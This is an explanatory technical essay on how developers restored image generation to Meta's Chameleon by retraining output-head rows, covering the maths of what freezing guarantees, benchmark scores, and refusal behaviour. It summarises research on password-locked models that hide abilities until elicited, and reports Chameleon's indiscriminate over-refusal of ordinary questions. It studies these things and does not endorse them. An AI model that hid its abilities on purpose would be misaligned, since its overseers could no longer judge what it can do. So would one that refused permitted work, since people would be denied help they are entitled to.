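The training loss suggests that Anole's predictions are spread widely. ICLR Blogposts report a loss of about 5 when they trained only the output head. Assuming natural logarithms, this is as uncertain, on average, as a choice among about 150 equally likely tokens. Guessing evenly among all 8,192 would give a loss of 9.0. The new rows therefore narrow the choice, but in most places many tokens remain plausible, as one would expect for the texture of grass or water.

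For the same reason, a loss well above zero doesn't mean the finetuning failed. Many pictures can fit the same prompt, so no set of image rows could predict which one the training data contains.

### The Align-Anything repetition

A group at Peking University restored Chameleon's image output again later in 2024. They needed a model that could generate both text and images for Align-Anything, their framework for training models on human preferences in text, images, audio and video. According to *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), Meta had not published a Chameleon with working image generation, so the group finetuned the released 7B model on LAION-Art. The history of the resulting model's download page, PKU-Alignment's *AA-chameleon-7b-base* (2024), begins on 12 September, about two months after Anole.

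The Align-Anything guide gives two descriptions of the training data that do not fully match. It first describes a subset of 4,600 pictures, or about 4.7 million image tokens, and later refers to "the full data" from LAION-Art. That phrase could mean the whole subset, but the guide does not specify.

It is also unclear whether the group trained the same parameters as Anole's developers. The guide says the group trained the output head and does not limit this to the image rows, while the paper says only that they finetuned the model. Taken literally, the guide means that the group trained 268 million parameters, eight times as many as Anole's developers did.

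Whether the text rows are trained matters more for text than for images. In the four-token example, training all four rows would have raised the correct image token's probability to 0.714 instead of 0.476, because the update would also have lowered both text logits. But the changed text rows would apply at every position, including where the model is writing ordinary sentences. The loss is still convex when the whole head is trained, so the argument about starting values holds in both cases.

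The repetition therefore confirms that a second team could restore image output with a few thousand pictures and, if the guide is accurate, without changing the backbone. It isn't a second test of training the image rows alone. It also doesn't test a very different kind of data, since both teams used art pictures from LAION.

Ji and colleagues also measured the restored model, which they call "Chameleon-7B" in their tables. It started at −0.80 on ImageReward, an automatic scorer trained on 137,000 expert comparisons of generated images, where higher is better. Their strongest preference training raised this to −0.44 and raised the model's score for mixed text and image answers on InterleavedBench from 1.63 to 1.78. A model with restored image output can therefore be trained further in the ordinary way, though these gains came from additional data and methods.

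The guide also compares Anole with AA-Chameleon-7B-Plus, an Align-Anything model that the group had finetuned further on its own collection of mixed text and image examples. On 500 prompts with mixed text and images, GPT-4o preferred the Align-Anything model 240 times, preferred Anole 175 times and called 85 cases equal, which is a win rate of 57.8 percent excluding ties. Because of the further finetuning, this figure is not a comparison of the two restorations alone.

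The guide shows the model's answers to three requests before and after that extra training. Before it, the model answered two of them with text alone, although one asked for an edited version of a photograph and the other for a recipe suited to the pastry in a picture. For the third, it wrote instructions and then added an image. Afterward, all three answers included an image. The earlier model could already generate images, but in the interleaved setting it often did not produce the marker that starts one.

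## Whether the finetuning restored an ability or taught one

The released Chameleon did not produce images, but it did after a little finetuning. This alone does not show whether the finetuning brought out an ability the model still had or taught it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes eliciting a latent ability from teaching a missing one, and notes that the two cases can look identical before training. Eliciting an ability may take very little data and compute, whereas teaching one requires storing new predictive structure in the parameters.

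Meta's original Chameleon could generate images, but it is unclear how much of that ability the published weights still contained. The remaining ability could have been in the backbone or in what was left of the image rows. Safety tuning could also have destroyed part of the original ability, in which case the finetuning had to teach that part again.

### Camels from four faces

In the most informative experiment, described in ICLR Blogposts, Anole's developers trained the output head of the released Chameleon on only four images of human faces until the loss converged. The resulting model could generate images of camels, wine glasses, dogs and valleys.

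The four training pictures amount to 4,096 image tokens, or about 6.7 kilobytes at 13 bits per token, and they all show faces. The finetuning can't have taught the model what a camel looks like, or which shapes go with the word. That knowledge must have been in the weights Meta published.

The evidence is a few sample pictures. The developers give no score and do not say how many attempts they made, so the pictures may be the best of many. Such selection matters less here than usual, because a model with no knowledge of camels would almost never produce a picture of one by choosing 1,024 tokens at random. The developers also say they trained the output head, but they do not say whether they again trained only the image rows.

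They conclude that the transformer layers had acquired "a substantial amount of multimodal knowledge" in pretraining, and that training the output head brings out this knowledge but can hardly add to it. The experiment supports the claim about pretraining well, with one complication about where the knowledge was.

### Whether the original image rows partly survived

Four pictures contain at most 4,096 different codes, which is half the codebook, and probably far fewer, because real photographs repeat many codes. At least half of the image rows therefore belong to tokens that were never the correct answer during this training. Training could only lower those tokens' scores and could not teach the model where to use them.

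With thousands of pictures, the starting values of the rows hardly matter because the loss is convex. With four pictures they can matter a great deal. Under plain gradient descent, all the updates to a row add up to

$$w_v^{\text{new}} = w_v^{\text{old}} - \sum_n a_{v,n}\, h_n$$

where $h_n$ is the hidden state at training position $n$ and $a_{v,n}$ combines the step sizes and prediction errors there. The change consists entirely of hidden states from the training pictures. Any part of the old row that is perpendicular to all of them stays exactly as it was.

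Hidden states from four faces are probably similar to one another, so training on them barely changes the output embeddings in many of the 4,096 dimensions. When the model draws a camel, its hidden states will point partly in those directions, where the embeddings' old values still determine the scores. If the old values were pure noise, they would add random amounts to the scores of thousands of tokens, and the picture should be much worse.

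The camels therefore suggest that the rows Meta published still contained part of their original values, as they would if Meta had added noise to the trained rows instead of replacing them. A small correction could then have a large effect. Hidden states inside pictures may share a large common component. Much of the noise would then act as a fixed error in each token's score, and training on any picture would push down tokens that score too high. This is an inference from one informal experiment, and nobody is known to have tested it.

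Another possible explanation is that the model might need only a fraction of the codebook to draw a recognisable camel, because many codes stand for similar patches. The four pictures would have supplied codes for skin, hair, edges and plain backgrounds, and training would have made the unused tokens less likely. It is unclear how well codes for faces work for other subjects. According to *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, the tokenizer is designed with extra loss terms for faces and other salient regions, so some codes may be specialised for facial detail.

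Two simple tests could decide between the explanations. One is to count the codes in the generated camels that never occurred in the four faces. If many such codes appear and fit the picture, their rows must have kept useful values. The other is to replace the image rows with random numbers before training on the same four faces and see whether the camels still appear.

### An experiment without the old rows

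*Orthus*, from another group (Kou, Jin and colleagues, 2024), is an image generator built on Chameleon 7B that doesn't use the old image rows. It keeps Chameleon's backbone and adds a second output head for images. This head is a small diffusion network that takes the hidden state at one position and generates the 256 numbers that describe the next patch, without choosing a code from the codebook. Text still goes through the ordinary output head.

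They trained only this new head and the module that feeds images into the backbone, which together have 0.3 billion parameters. Training used 10,000 images without captions and took nine hours on eight A100 GPUs. They report that the resulting base model could generate image features and had kept its ability to generate text.

The diffusion head started from scratch, so remnants of the old image rows cannot explain its success. The hidden states must contain a good deal of information about the next patch. The test is imperfect because the new head has several layers and can compute more than a single matrix can. Kou and colleagues also took their scores from a later version, in which they had trained the backbone too.

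### More pictures, same mistakes

If the backbone already holds most of the ability, training the output head on more images should soon stop helping. Anole reports roughly this result from enlarging its dataset twice.

They started with 30,000 high-quality images, about five times as many as before, and saw no noticeable improvement. The pictures were attractive but often left out part of the request. For example, the model drew no pedestrians when asked for a city at night with sidewalks and pedestrians.

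They then added 100,000 images from JourneyDB, a set of pictures made with the commercial image generator Midjourney. Faces became more accurate and waterfalls better shaped, but a figure meant to be holding a guitar still had none. The model did not improve significantly even on prompts from the JourneyDB training data. Whatever the dataset, it drew some categories well, such as animals, and drew others poorly even though the training pictures included them.

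A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation. The JourneyDB images come to about 102 million image tokens, so each image row had an average of 12,500 positive examples in one pass through the data, three times as many as it has parameters. Finetuning probably brought the rows close to the best possible values for those hidden states. If a hidden state contains no information about a guitar, changing the image rows cannot make the model draw one.

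These comparisons are again based only on pictures, as is the evaluation in the original Anole paper. Chern and colleagues judged there that the images "closely adhere to the given instructions" but listed more precise instruction following as a goal for future work. The later experiments suggest that training the output head alone won't achieve that goal.

### The larger model and GenEval

The developers also applied the same finetuning to the larger Chameleon. Given the same prompts, it produced richer pictures, with details that the 7B model had missed, such as a sunset and rising smoke. It also scored about 10 percent higher on GenEval.

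*GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023) is an automatic test that uses object-detection programs to check whether generated pictures have the objects, numbers, colours and positions specified in the prompt. Ghosh found strong agreement between its results and human judgements. Its 553 prompts fall into six categories, which *RAISE* (2026) lists as single objects, two objects, counting, colours, position and attribute binding (giving each of two objects its own colour). The overall score, from 0 to 1, is the average of the category scores.

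In *Thinking with Generated Images*, Chern and colleagues trained Anole further on 50,000 JourneyDB images and measured a low overall score of 0.30. The model drew a single requested object correctly 84 percent of the time and got the colour right 59 percent of the time. It did much worse with several objects, drawing two together in 20 percent of cases, the right number of objects in 11 percent, two objects with different colours in 4 percent and objects in the right relative position in 2 percent.

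The developers do not publish the two scores behind the 10 percent, so it could be a relative gain or a gain of ten percentage points. If the smaller model had scored 0.30, the larger one would have scored 0.33 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. Either gain would be consistent with the backbone setting the limit, since both models had the same finetuning. But the larger model has longer hidden states, so its image rows have more parameters to train, which could also explain the gain.

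GenEval has its own limits. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) cites a test in which people judged 96.7 percent of one strong generator's pictures correct, while its GenEval score was 82.1 percent. Scores also vary with the testers' settings. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, scores 0.43 in Kou and colleagues' comparison and 0.40 in Alpha-VLLM's. A three-point difference between papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

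### Why training the whole model made things worse

When Anole finetuned all of Chameleon under the same conditions as the image rows, the model produced only striped pictures, even though training more parameters usually lets a model fit new data better.

A study of image classifiers offers a possible reason. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared training only a new last layer with training the whole network. It tested both methods on data like the training data and on data that differed from it, such as sketches instead of photographs, and averaged the results over ten pairs of datasets.

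| Method | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on different data |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 83% | 66% |
| Whole network | 85% | 59% |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the worse results on different data to feature distortion. The new last layer starts out random, and the earlier layers adapt to it while it is still learning. This changes how the network represents inputs like those in the training data but leaves its representations of other inputs mostly as they were. The last layer then learns to use the changed representations and works poorly with the others. They proved this for a simplified network with two linear layers, and also found that the effect depends on good pretrained features. With weaker features, or with test data close to the training data, training every layer could work better than training only the last one.

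The released Chameleon had a particularly bad last layer to start from. The gradient that reaches the backbone at one position is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_v (p_v - y_v)\, w_v$$

which is a weighted sum of the output embeddings. If the image rows are largely noise, this sum is too, and the first updates push the backbone in more or less random directions. Freezing the backbone blocks this damage entirely. It also keeps the representations of camels and valleys intact while the new rows learn from faces, which is an extreme case of testing on different data.

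Kumar and colleagues recommend training the last layer first and then the whole network. In their experiments, this was 10 percentage points more accurate on data unlike the training data than training everything from the start, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Anole's developers followed the same order, finetuning all the model's parameters once its image rows worked. The training loss fell from about 5 to 0.005, but the pictures were completely chaotic.

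Noisy image rows cannot explain that second failure. Memorisation is a more likely cause than the one the developers suspected, which is that training gets stuck in one of cross-entropy's many local minima. A loss near zero is not a sign of being stuck at a poor solution. A loss of 0.005 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 99.5 percent. Many different pictures would fit any prompt, so the model could only assign such high probabilities if it had memorised the training pictures. During training, the model always receives the correct beginning of a picture, but during generation it soon produces a token that no training picture had at that point, and a memorised sequence doesn't show how to continue from there.

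### The reconstruction loss

The developers got better pictures from full finetuning by adding a second loss. An extra linear layer converts the hidden state at each image position into 256 numbers, and the training program compares these with the codebook vector of the correct patch. With $p_i$ for the converted hidden state, $c_i$ for the correct vector and $\lambda$ for a chosen weight, the total loss for one picture is

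$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{1024 \cdot 256} \sum_{i=1}^{1024} \lVert p_i - c_i \rVert^2$$

Cross-entropy does not depend on how similar the codes are. If the correct patch is light blue sky, giving probability to a slightly darker blue raises the loss as much as giving the same probability to brick. The reconstruction loss penalises brick more because its codebook vector is further from the correct one. This loss can only help if the backbone is trainable, since with frozen hidden states it would affect only the extra layer.

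The developers ran a test on only 2,000 pictures so that overfitting would show. A weight of 0.5 prevented the collapse and gave more varied images. Higher weights made the images too smooth, probably because squared error is lowest for the average of all plausible patches, and averaging many textures produces a blur. Kou and colleagues had the same problem when they trained their image head on squared error alone, and their pictures had little detail or variety of colour.

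The 2,000-picture result again consists of sample images, without scores. In the later test on 50,000 JourneyDB images, scores rose from 0.30 without the reconstruction loss to 0.32 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.33 at a weight of 1, then fell to 0.31 at a weight of 5. The largest gain was only 0.03.

Full finetuning also works with far more data. Alpha-VLLM trained Lumina-mGPT from Chameleon's weights on 10 million image-text pairs. The 7B version took a week on 32 A100s, or about 5,400 GPU-hours. Training diverged without z-loss. Anole's developers had tried z-loss on 10,000 examples and seen no clear benefit, so the amount of data may have mattered more than z-loss.

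### How the scores compare

The following GenEval scores all belong to Chameleon or models built from it.

| Model | Training beyond Meta's | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon 7B with image output, withheld by Meta | none | 0.39 |
| Anole, further trained (Chern and colleagues) | 50,000 images | 0.30 |
| The same with reconstruction loss | 50,000 images | 0.33 |
| Anole 7B, fully finetuned (ICLR Blogposts) | amount not given | over 0.39 |
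| Chameleon 7B, further trained (Kou and colleagues) | same mixture as Orthus | 0.43 |
| Anole, trained to critique its pictures, first attempt (Chern and colleagues) | about 4 million pairs and 40,000 examples | 0.45 |
| Lumina-mGPT (Alpha-VLLM) | 10 million pairs | 0.56 |
| Orthus (Kou and colleagues) | image questions and captioned pictures | 0.58 |

The testers obtained the scores of 0.30 and 0.33 without guidance, which adds a run without the prompt at each step. Both scores would probably have been higher with guidance.

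None of these scores is for Anole as first released, with only the image rows retrained, so it is unknown how much of Meta's 0.39 the half-hour of finetuning recovered. The fully finetuned model matched the withheld one, but its finetuning could change the whole backbone, so the match doesn't show that the released backbone alone was still as good as the original.

Orthus and Lumina-mGPT scored well above 0.39. Their developers started with an ability the backbone already had, then taught the model more using hundreds to thousands of times as much data as Anole used. Even these scores are low by current standards. *RAISE* reports 0.94 for a method that repeatedly checks and revises an image generator's pictures without retraining the generator.

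### Abilities hidden on purpose

In most models, nobody can be certain whether an ability is missing or hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. They finetuned language models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good answers by finetuning without the password, using the model's performance with the password as the benchmark.

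The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, finding faults in code, and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Each image example, by contrast, has 1,024 training targets.

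Recovery also extended beyond the kinds of examples used in training. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on problems from one area of mathematics, the models did well in the others too. Some of this transfer occurred even when they had locked each area with a different password. Similarly, Anole generated images of camels after being trained on images of faces.

In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock a hidden ability as models locked by later finetuning. Meta disabled Chameleon's image output after pretraining, which resembles the easier case.

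Good examples were important. When trained on a weaker model's answers, the locked models often stayed well below their full performance, however many answers they received. Training on rewards alone failed when a model's visible answers were random, because the model never produced an answer worth rewarding. Chameleon with noisy image rows would have much the same problem. But good examples of image output are easy to get, since the tokenizer can turn any photograph into one.

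Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. The password guarantees that such a prompt exists for their models, but no prompt can repair Chameleon's image rows. By their definition, the released model did not possess image generation, even though most of what it needed was still in its weights. They note that the definition leaves out abilities that finetuning could easily elicit and that people with access to the weights could exploit.

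### The cost of teaching images to a text model

Teaching image output to a model that has never had it takes far more training. In *Learning Vision-Language Alignment in Unified LLMs with 24 Text Tokens per Image*, Irmiger, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from Llama 3.2 3B, a text-only model from Meta. They added image tokens to its vocabulary, randomly initialized their input and output embeddings, and trained the model to predict text and image tokens in one sequence.

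The team first trained the model on 13.2 million images without captions (about 54 billion image tokens), then on 3.8 million captioned images (about 20 billion tokens). They mixed ordinary text into both stages to limit the loss of language ability. Each run took about 1,500 hours of processing on Nvidia's GH200, a newer chip than the A100.

Anole's finetuning used 5,859 images and four A100 hours. Irmiger and colleagues used about 2,900 times as many images for a model less than half the size. But they also had to teach their model to read images, which Chameleon could already do, and they did not look for the smallest dataset that would work. Their evidence for image output consists of samples in which the model completes a partly shown image, so the quality of the two models cannot be compared directly. Even so, such a large gap is hard to explain unless Chameleon's published weights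 already contained most of what it needed to generate images.

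## What happens to image understanding, text output and refusals

Anole's developers froze everything except the image rows of the output head, so the effect on the model's text and image understanding follows mostly from the mathematics of that head. But the frozen weights do not guarantee that the images the model generates are safe.

### What freezing guarantees

Let $x_1, \dots, x_i$ be the tokens so far, including the image tokens of any picture the user supplied. With $E$ for the input embeddings and $F$ for the backbone, the hidden state at position $i$ is

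$$h_i = F(E[x_1], \dots, E[x_i])$$

Retraining changes neither $E$ nor $F$, so a given sequence produces the same hidden states before and after. The text rows also keep their values, so every text token keeps its logit. For two text tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{z_a - z_b}$$

The odds between two text tokens stay the same whatever values the new image rows take. The image logits appear only in the softmax denominator, which cancels in the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

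If a logit mask blocks the image tokens, they also drop out of the softmax denominator. Each text token, and therefore each complete answer, then has the same probability as in Meta's release under the same mask. This covers image understanding, because a caption is also a sequence of text tokens that the model computes with $E$, $F$ and the text rows. Apart from rounding, the result is exact for every prompt.

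Without a mask, let $P_I$ be the total probability of all image tokens at a position, and $q_v$ the probability that text token $v$ would have with the mask. Then

$$p_v = (1 - P_I)\, q_v$$

so all text tokens lose the same fraction of their probability. The four-token model used earlier to illustrate one update has both cases. The last column repeats the update with the text rows trained as well.

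| Quantity | Before | Image rows trained | All rows trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, no mask | 0.610 | 0.355 | 0.116 |
| Text B, no mask | 0.225 | 0.130 | 0.112 |
| Ratio of A to B | 2.72 | 2.72 | 1.04 |
| Text A, image tokens masked | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.509 |
| Text B, image tokens masked | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.491 |

Training all the rows of the output head nearly erases the model's preference for text A. The damage would usually be smaller in a real model, since the hidden states in ordinary text differ from those inside pictures. But text output is no longer guaranteed to stay the same, even with a mask. The developers of Align-Anything, who repeated the finetuning, may have trained the whole output head, and they did not report a separate test of text or image understanding.

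In Anole, the usual mask does not block the two marker tokens. If the developers retrained the rows for these tokens too, their probabilities could rise or fall slightly even under the mask, but the relative probabilities of ordinary words would not change.

Chern and colleagues wrote that they wanted to restore Chameleon's image output "without compromising" its text generation and understanding, but their evaluation consists of sample pictures and illustrated answers. Their download page lists text generation and multimodal understanding among Anole's functions but gives no performance figures. In ICLR Blogposts, the developers state that they succeeded, again without a benchmark comparison.

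For masked text, the mathematics is stronger evidence for their claim than a benchmark could be, provided that they left the other parameters unchanged. Anyone with both models can check this by subtracting one set of weights from the other. The difference should be zero everywhere except in the image rows and possibly the markers' rows.

### Stray image tokens in ordinary text

Small losses of probability to image tokens add up over a long answer. If the image tokens had a total probability of one in a thousand at every position, a 300-token answer would contain none about 74 percent of the time. A stray image token also becomes part of the context, so the model then continues a different sequence and its later hidden states can differ as well.

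Training on pictures alone may make stray tokens more likely. At one training position, the updates to all the image rows add up to

$$\sum_{v \in I} \eta\,(y_v - p_v)\, h = \eta\,(1 - P_I)\, h$$

This sum points towards the hidden state $h$ as long as text tokens have any probability there. The average image logit therefore rises at every text position whose hidden state has a positive dot product with $h$. If the data contain no text, a text token is never the correct answer, so nothing in the training directly corrects the rise.

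The size of the effect in Anole depends on how much the hidden states of text and pictures overlap, which the developers do not report. The released Chameleon is not a clean baseline, because its noisy image rows could also produce stray tokens.

In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Tar, a family of models that read and generate both text and images, did occasionally emit image-related tokens on text-only tasks. They regard this as a sign that shared decoding may cause interference, but not as the main explanation for Tar's weaker safety. For a user who wants only text from Anole, the mask prevents image tokens from appearing in the output.

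### Text written after a generated picture

In one example from Chern and colleagues, a user asks what colour a polar bear's fur is and requests a photograph. Anole first generates the picture, then writes that the fur is white and that "the image above" shows a polar bear in its natural habitat. The hidden states for this text depend on the picture's 1,024 image tokens, which the released Chameleon would not have generated.

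Given exactly the same tokens, Anole and the released model would assign the same relative odds to any two possible next words. This guarantee doesn't extend to whole conversations, because Anole can now add pictures to its own context, and a badly drawn picture can cause errors in the text that follows.

Experiments with other models suggest that this risk is real. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026) pairs models that read images with separate image generators and compares answers from text alone with answers given after generating an image, across nine benchmarks. Accuracy fell in every pairing on ChartQAPro, a test with questions about charts, and on VSTAR, a test of visual search. The largest losses were around 31 percentage points. The few gains across the chart, logic, visual-search and cross-modal tasks were at most 1.9 points. These systems are built differently from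 Anole, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

Anole does badly at reasoning tasks of this kind. *Zebra-CoT* (2025) introduces a dataset of reasoning examples that mix text and pictures. Anole answered 6 of 142 test questions correctly (4.2 percent) before training on this dataset and 24 (16.9 percent) afterwards. Without a score for Chameleon on the same questions, it is unclear how much of the weakness came from the generated pictures and how much from the original model.

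### Models with shared or retrained input embeddings

The guarantee for image understanding depends on Chameleon's separate input and output embeddings. In a model with one shared matrix, retraining the image rows would also change how the model reads images. Prompts without images would still produce the same hidden states, so text-only conversations would keep the guarantee. The hidden states would change for prompts with images, so the developers would have to test image understanding after retraining.

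Orthus, the image generator that Kou and colleagues built on Chameleon, raises the same issue although it has no shared matrix. Instead of the input embedding of the nearest codebook entry, Orthus uses a weighted average of the embeddings of all the entries, in which nearer entries count for more:

$$e_i = \sum_j u_j\, \frac{e^{-d(v_i, c_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d(v_i, c_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch $i$, $c_j$ is codebook entry $j$, $u_j$ is its input embedding and $d$ measures distance. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the formula selects a single entry, as Chameleon originally did. Kou and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1 and trained this module together with the new image head, so their base model processes input images differently from Chameleon.

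Before its backbone is retrained, Orthus has an even stronger guarantee than Anole for text-only output. The text embeddings, backbone and text head stay the same, and the image head works outside the text softmax, so words lose no probability to newly trained image tokens. The guarantee covers only prompts without pictures, and it does not extend to the finished, retrained model.

### What full finetuning changed

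Training the backbone changes the hidden states, which can change every text logit. The training data then largely determine which abilities the model keeps.

After finetuning on text alone, Anole could do only text-to-text tasks. In a second experiment, described in ICLR Blogposts, its developers finetuned it on a mixture of text answers and pictures generated from text. Anole could still do both tasks, and it could still describe images even though the mixture had no image-description task. But it could no longer produce answers that alternate between text and pictures.

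A likely reason is that no example in the mixture switched from text to a picture and back within one answer. The model could learn to choose text or a picture at the start, but training never rewarded it for switching later. The developers recommend including examples that switch if the application needs such answers. They also cite research in which too many of these examples weakened a model's general performance. They give no scores for either experiment and don't say which proportions work best.

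*UnifiedVisual* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports image-understanding scores on six benchmarks for Anole finetuned on several mixtures of training data. The finetuning ran for two epochs on 64 Nvidia H100 processors. The paper's own dataset has 120,000 examples with generated images and 120,000 with text answers. A comparison mixture combines the same text answers with an equal amount of ordinary text-to-image data from LAION.

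| Training after Anole | RealWorldQA | MMVP | ScienceQA | VStar | MME | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 10.0 | 46.7 | 15.7 | 841 | 65.8 |
| Text answers and LAION pictures | 37.9 | 7.3 | 53.4 | 30.9 | 953 | 75.9 |
| Text-answer examples only | 37.9 | 20.0 | 55.2 | 29.8 | 1,317 | 72.1 |
| Image-generation examples only | 36.1 | 14.7 | 55.3 | 28.3 | 1,125 | 70.6 |
| Whole UnifiedVisual dataset | 39.7 | 24.0 | 56.2 | 33.0 | 1,371 | 76.1 |

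Most scores rose, so full finetuning does not have to damage image understanding. Finetuning on the mixture with LAION pictures lowered the MMVP score from 10.0 to 7.3 but raised the other five scores. MMVP questions come in pairs, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. With the same text-answer examples and no LAION pictures, the MMVP score doubled from 10.0 to 20.0, so the added pictures seem to have lowered the model's MMVP score.

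The first row has the most direct measurements of Anole's image understanding, and they are low. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in a picture, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would get an F1 score of 66.7, slightly more than Anole's 65.8.

Wang and colleagues did not test the released Chameleon, so Anole's low scores are not evidence that restoring image output harmed the model. The guarantee implies that Chameleon would have scored the same with the same prompts, decoding and mask, so Anole most likely inherited the low scores. Any difference between the two models would point to a change in the test set-up, stray image tokens or text rows that had changed after all.

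### Refusals in text

A refusal is a sequence of text tokens, so the guarantee also applies to refusals. With image tokens masked, Anole refuses a given request with exactly the same probability as the released Chameleon.

Chameleon refuses most harmful requests. Peng and colleagues tested Chameleon on the five text-output tasks in Uni-SafeBench, a set of 2,939 harmful requests covering seven kinds of task. It gave safe responses to 99.3 percent of the requests in those five tasks and explicitly refused 82.7 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B judged the responses, and its verdicts on whether a response was safe in context agreed with those of human experts 94 percent of the time.

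Chameleon refused between 93 and 99 percent of harmful questions about pictures. It refused only 46 percent of requests for harmful text without a picture, but 99.8 percent of its responses to those requests were safe, including harmless replies that didn't explicitly refuse.

Part of this safety comes from refusing too much, which Peng and colleagues call "Indiscriminate Refusal". Chameleon's accuracy on MMBench, an ordinary test of image understanding, was 24.5 percent, the lowest of all the models tested and about what guessing among four options would give. Refusals may also have lowered Anole's scores on the understanding benchmarks, since a refused question counts as a wrong answer.

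If Peng and colleagues used the 7B version, a masked Anole would get the same refusal and safety scores under the same conditions. They could not test Chameleon's image output, so the 99.3 percent figure covers only behaviour that Anole's developers did not change.

Models that developers retrained more extensively refused harmful requests less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text model, responded safely to 98.1 percent of harmful text requests. Tar-7B and Bagel, which are built on it and can also generate images, responded safely to 66.0 and 51.4 percent.

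To study the mechanism, Peng and colleagues gave the three models 630 harmful text prompts and measured the probabilities of the first answer token. Their "refusal margin" compares tokens that begin a refusal with the alternatives, and a positive value means refusal is more likely.

| Model | Probability of a refusal token | Refusal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.942 | +7.5 |
| Tar-7B | 0.173 | −6.4 |
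| Bagel | 0.00002 | −11.9 |

Retraining only the image-token rows of Chameleon's output embeddings cannot cause a shift like this among text tokens, because the odds between each refusal token and any word that could begin a helpful answer stay the same. If image tokens are not masked, they can take probability from the refusal token, but they reduce the probability of the helpful words by the same proportion.

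### Requests for pictures

When a user asks for a harmful picture, the model can refuse only if it is allowed to write text. In an interleaved mode that blocks image codes outside pictures, the model starts its answer with either a word or the begin-image marker. If the marker's row is unchanged from Meta's release, each option has the same probability as in the released model, so whatever refusals Meta's safety tuning taught for such requests remain. If Anole's developers retrained that row, a picture may have become more or less likely relative to a refusal.

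An image-only mode leaves no such choice. The text logits are still unchanged, but they no longer affect the output, so whether the picture is harmful depends on what the backbone can compose and on how the new rows score the image tokens.

Safety tuning might still have indirectly made harmful images harder to compose, because it changed the backbone that produces the hidden states during image generation. An experiment on another model gives some reason to doubt this. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro, an open model that also generates images as token sequences, to refuse requests for pictures of one harmless subject, which stood in for unsafe content.

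On average over three training runs, the model refused 89 percent of direct requests and 24 percent of less direct ones. It accepted all requests for other subjects. But in Janus-Pro's standard image mode, it could still draw the subject it had learned to refuse, no worse than before the refusal training. The team had trained only the language backbone, which is evidently not enough to remove an image ability.

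The same paper gives a broader reason why training on text may not carry over to pictures. Aerni and colleagues finetuned Janus-Pro and Harmon, a smaller model, to generate 600 invented faces, each from a person's name. Both models learned to draw the right eye colour, hair and accessories. When asked about the same features in text, they were about a third as accurate and barely better than guessing. A model therefore can't always describe in text what it has learned to draw, even if the same backbone handles both.

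None of this was measured on Chameleon. Meta's safety tuning was probably much more extensive than the Janus-Pro experiment, and its effect on the images the backbone can compose is unknown. Chern and colleagues write that they "have not aligned the image generation capabilities" of Anole to ensure safety, and they ask users to be cautious and to report worrying behaviour. They trained it on art pictures, with no examples of refusals.

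### Safety tests of image output in similar models

In Uni-SafeBench, Peng and colleagues asked for unsafe images from five other open models (Emu3, Janus-Pro, JanusFlow, Tar-1.5B and Harmon), and each had a refusal rate of 0.000. They attribute this to image pipelines that are separate from the models' text answers, which makes refusing structurally difficult. Emu3 is the closest of the five to Chameleon because it also represents text and images as tokens from a fixed list.

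Even so, between 66 and 76 percent of these models' responses counted as safe. Emu3's images were safe 71 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for its answers to harmful text requests. A model that never refuses can still score well if it fails to draw what the user wanted. Peng and colleagues suggest that Bagel may score highly for privacy because it cannot draw recognisable people.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark, found that models were less safe when producing pictures than when producing text. It tested 15 models on 6,802 harmful scenarios, and three other models judged the results. The judges' averaged risk ratings correlated closely with human ratings (0.96). The percentages below are the shares of responses to text-only requests that violated the safety criteria.

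| Model | Picture requested | Text requested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 36.4% |
| Show-o | 60.6% | 15.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 50.3% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 54.5% |

The gap varies a lot between models, and Nexus-GEN had nearly equal rates of 42.6 and 43.1 percent. Emu3 had the opposite result in Uni-SafeBench, so pictures are not always the less safe output. The two benchmarks use different requests and judges, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

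Neither benchmark includes Anole, and neither does *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026). The latter compares unsafe image generation in five models that both read and generate images, including Janus-Pro and Bagel, with two versions of Stable Diffusion. None of the three evaluations therefore measures how often Anole produces harmful images, and Chameleon's excellent text score doesn't measure this either.

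A safety test of Anole would have to distinguish safe behaviour from poor drawing. Anole often fails to draw several requested objects together, so many harmful requests for such images would fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Harmless requests of similar complexity would give a baseline for these failures. Testers would also need to report results for the interleaved and image-only modes separately, since the model can refuse in text only when it is in interleaved mode.

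## Which restrictions survive finetuning

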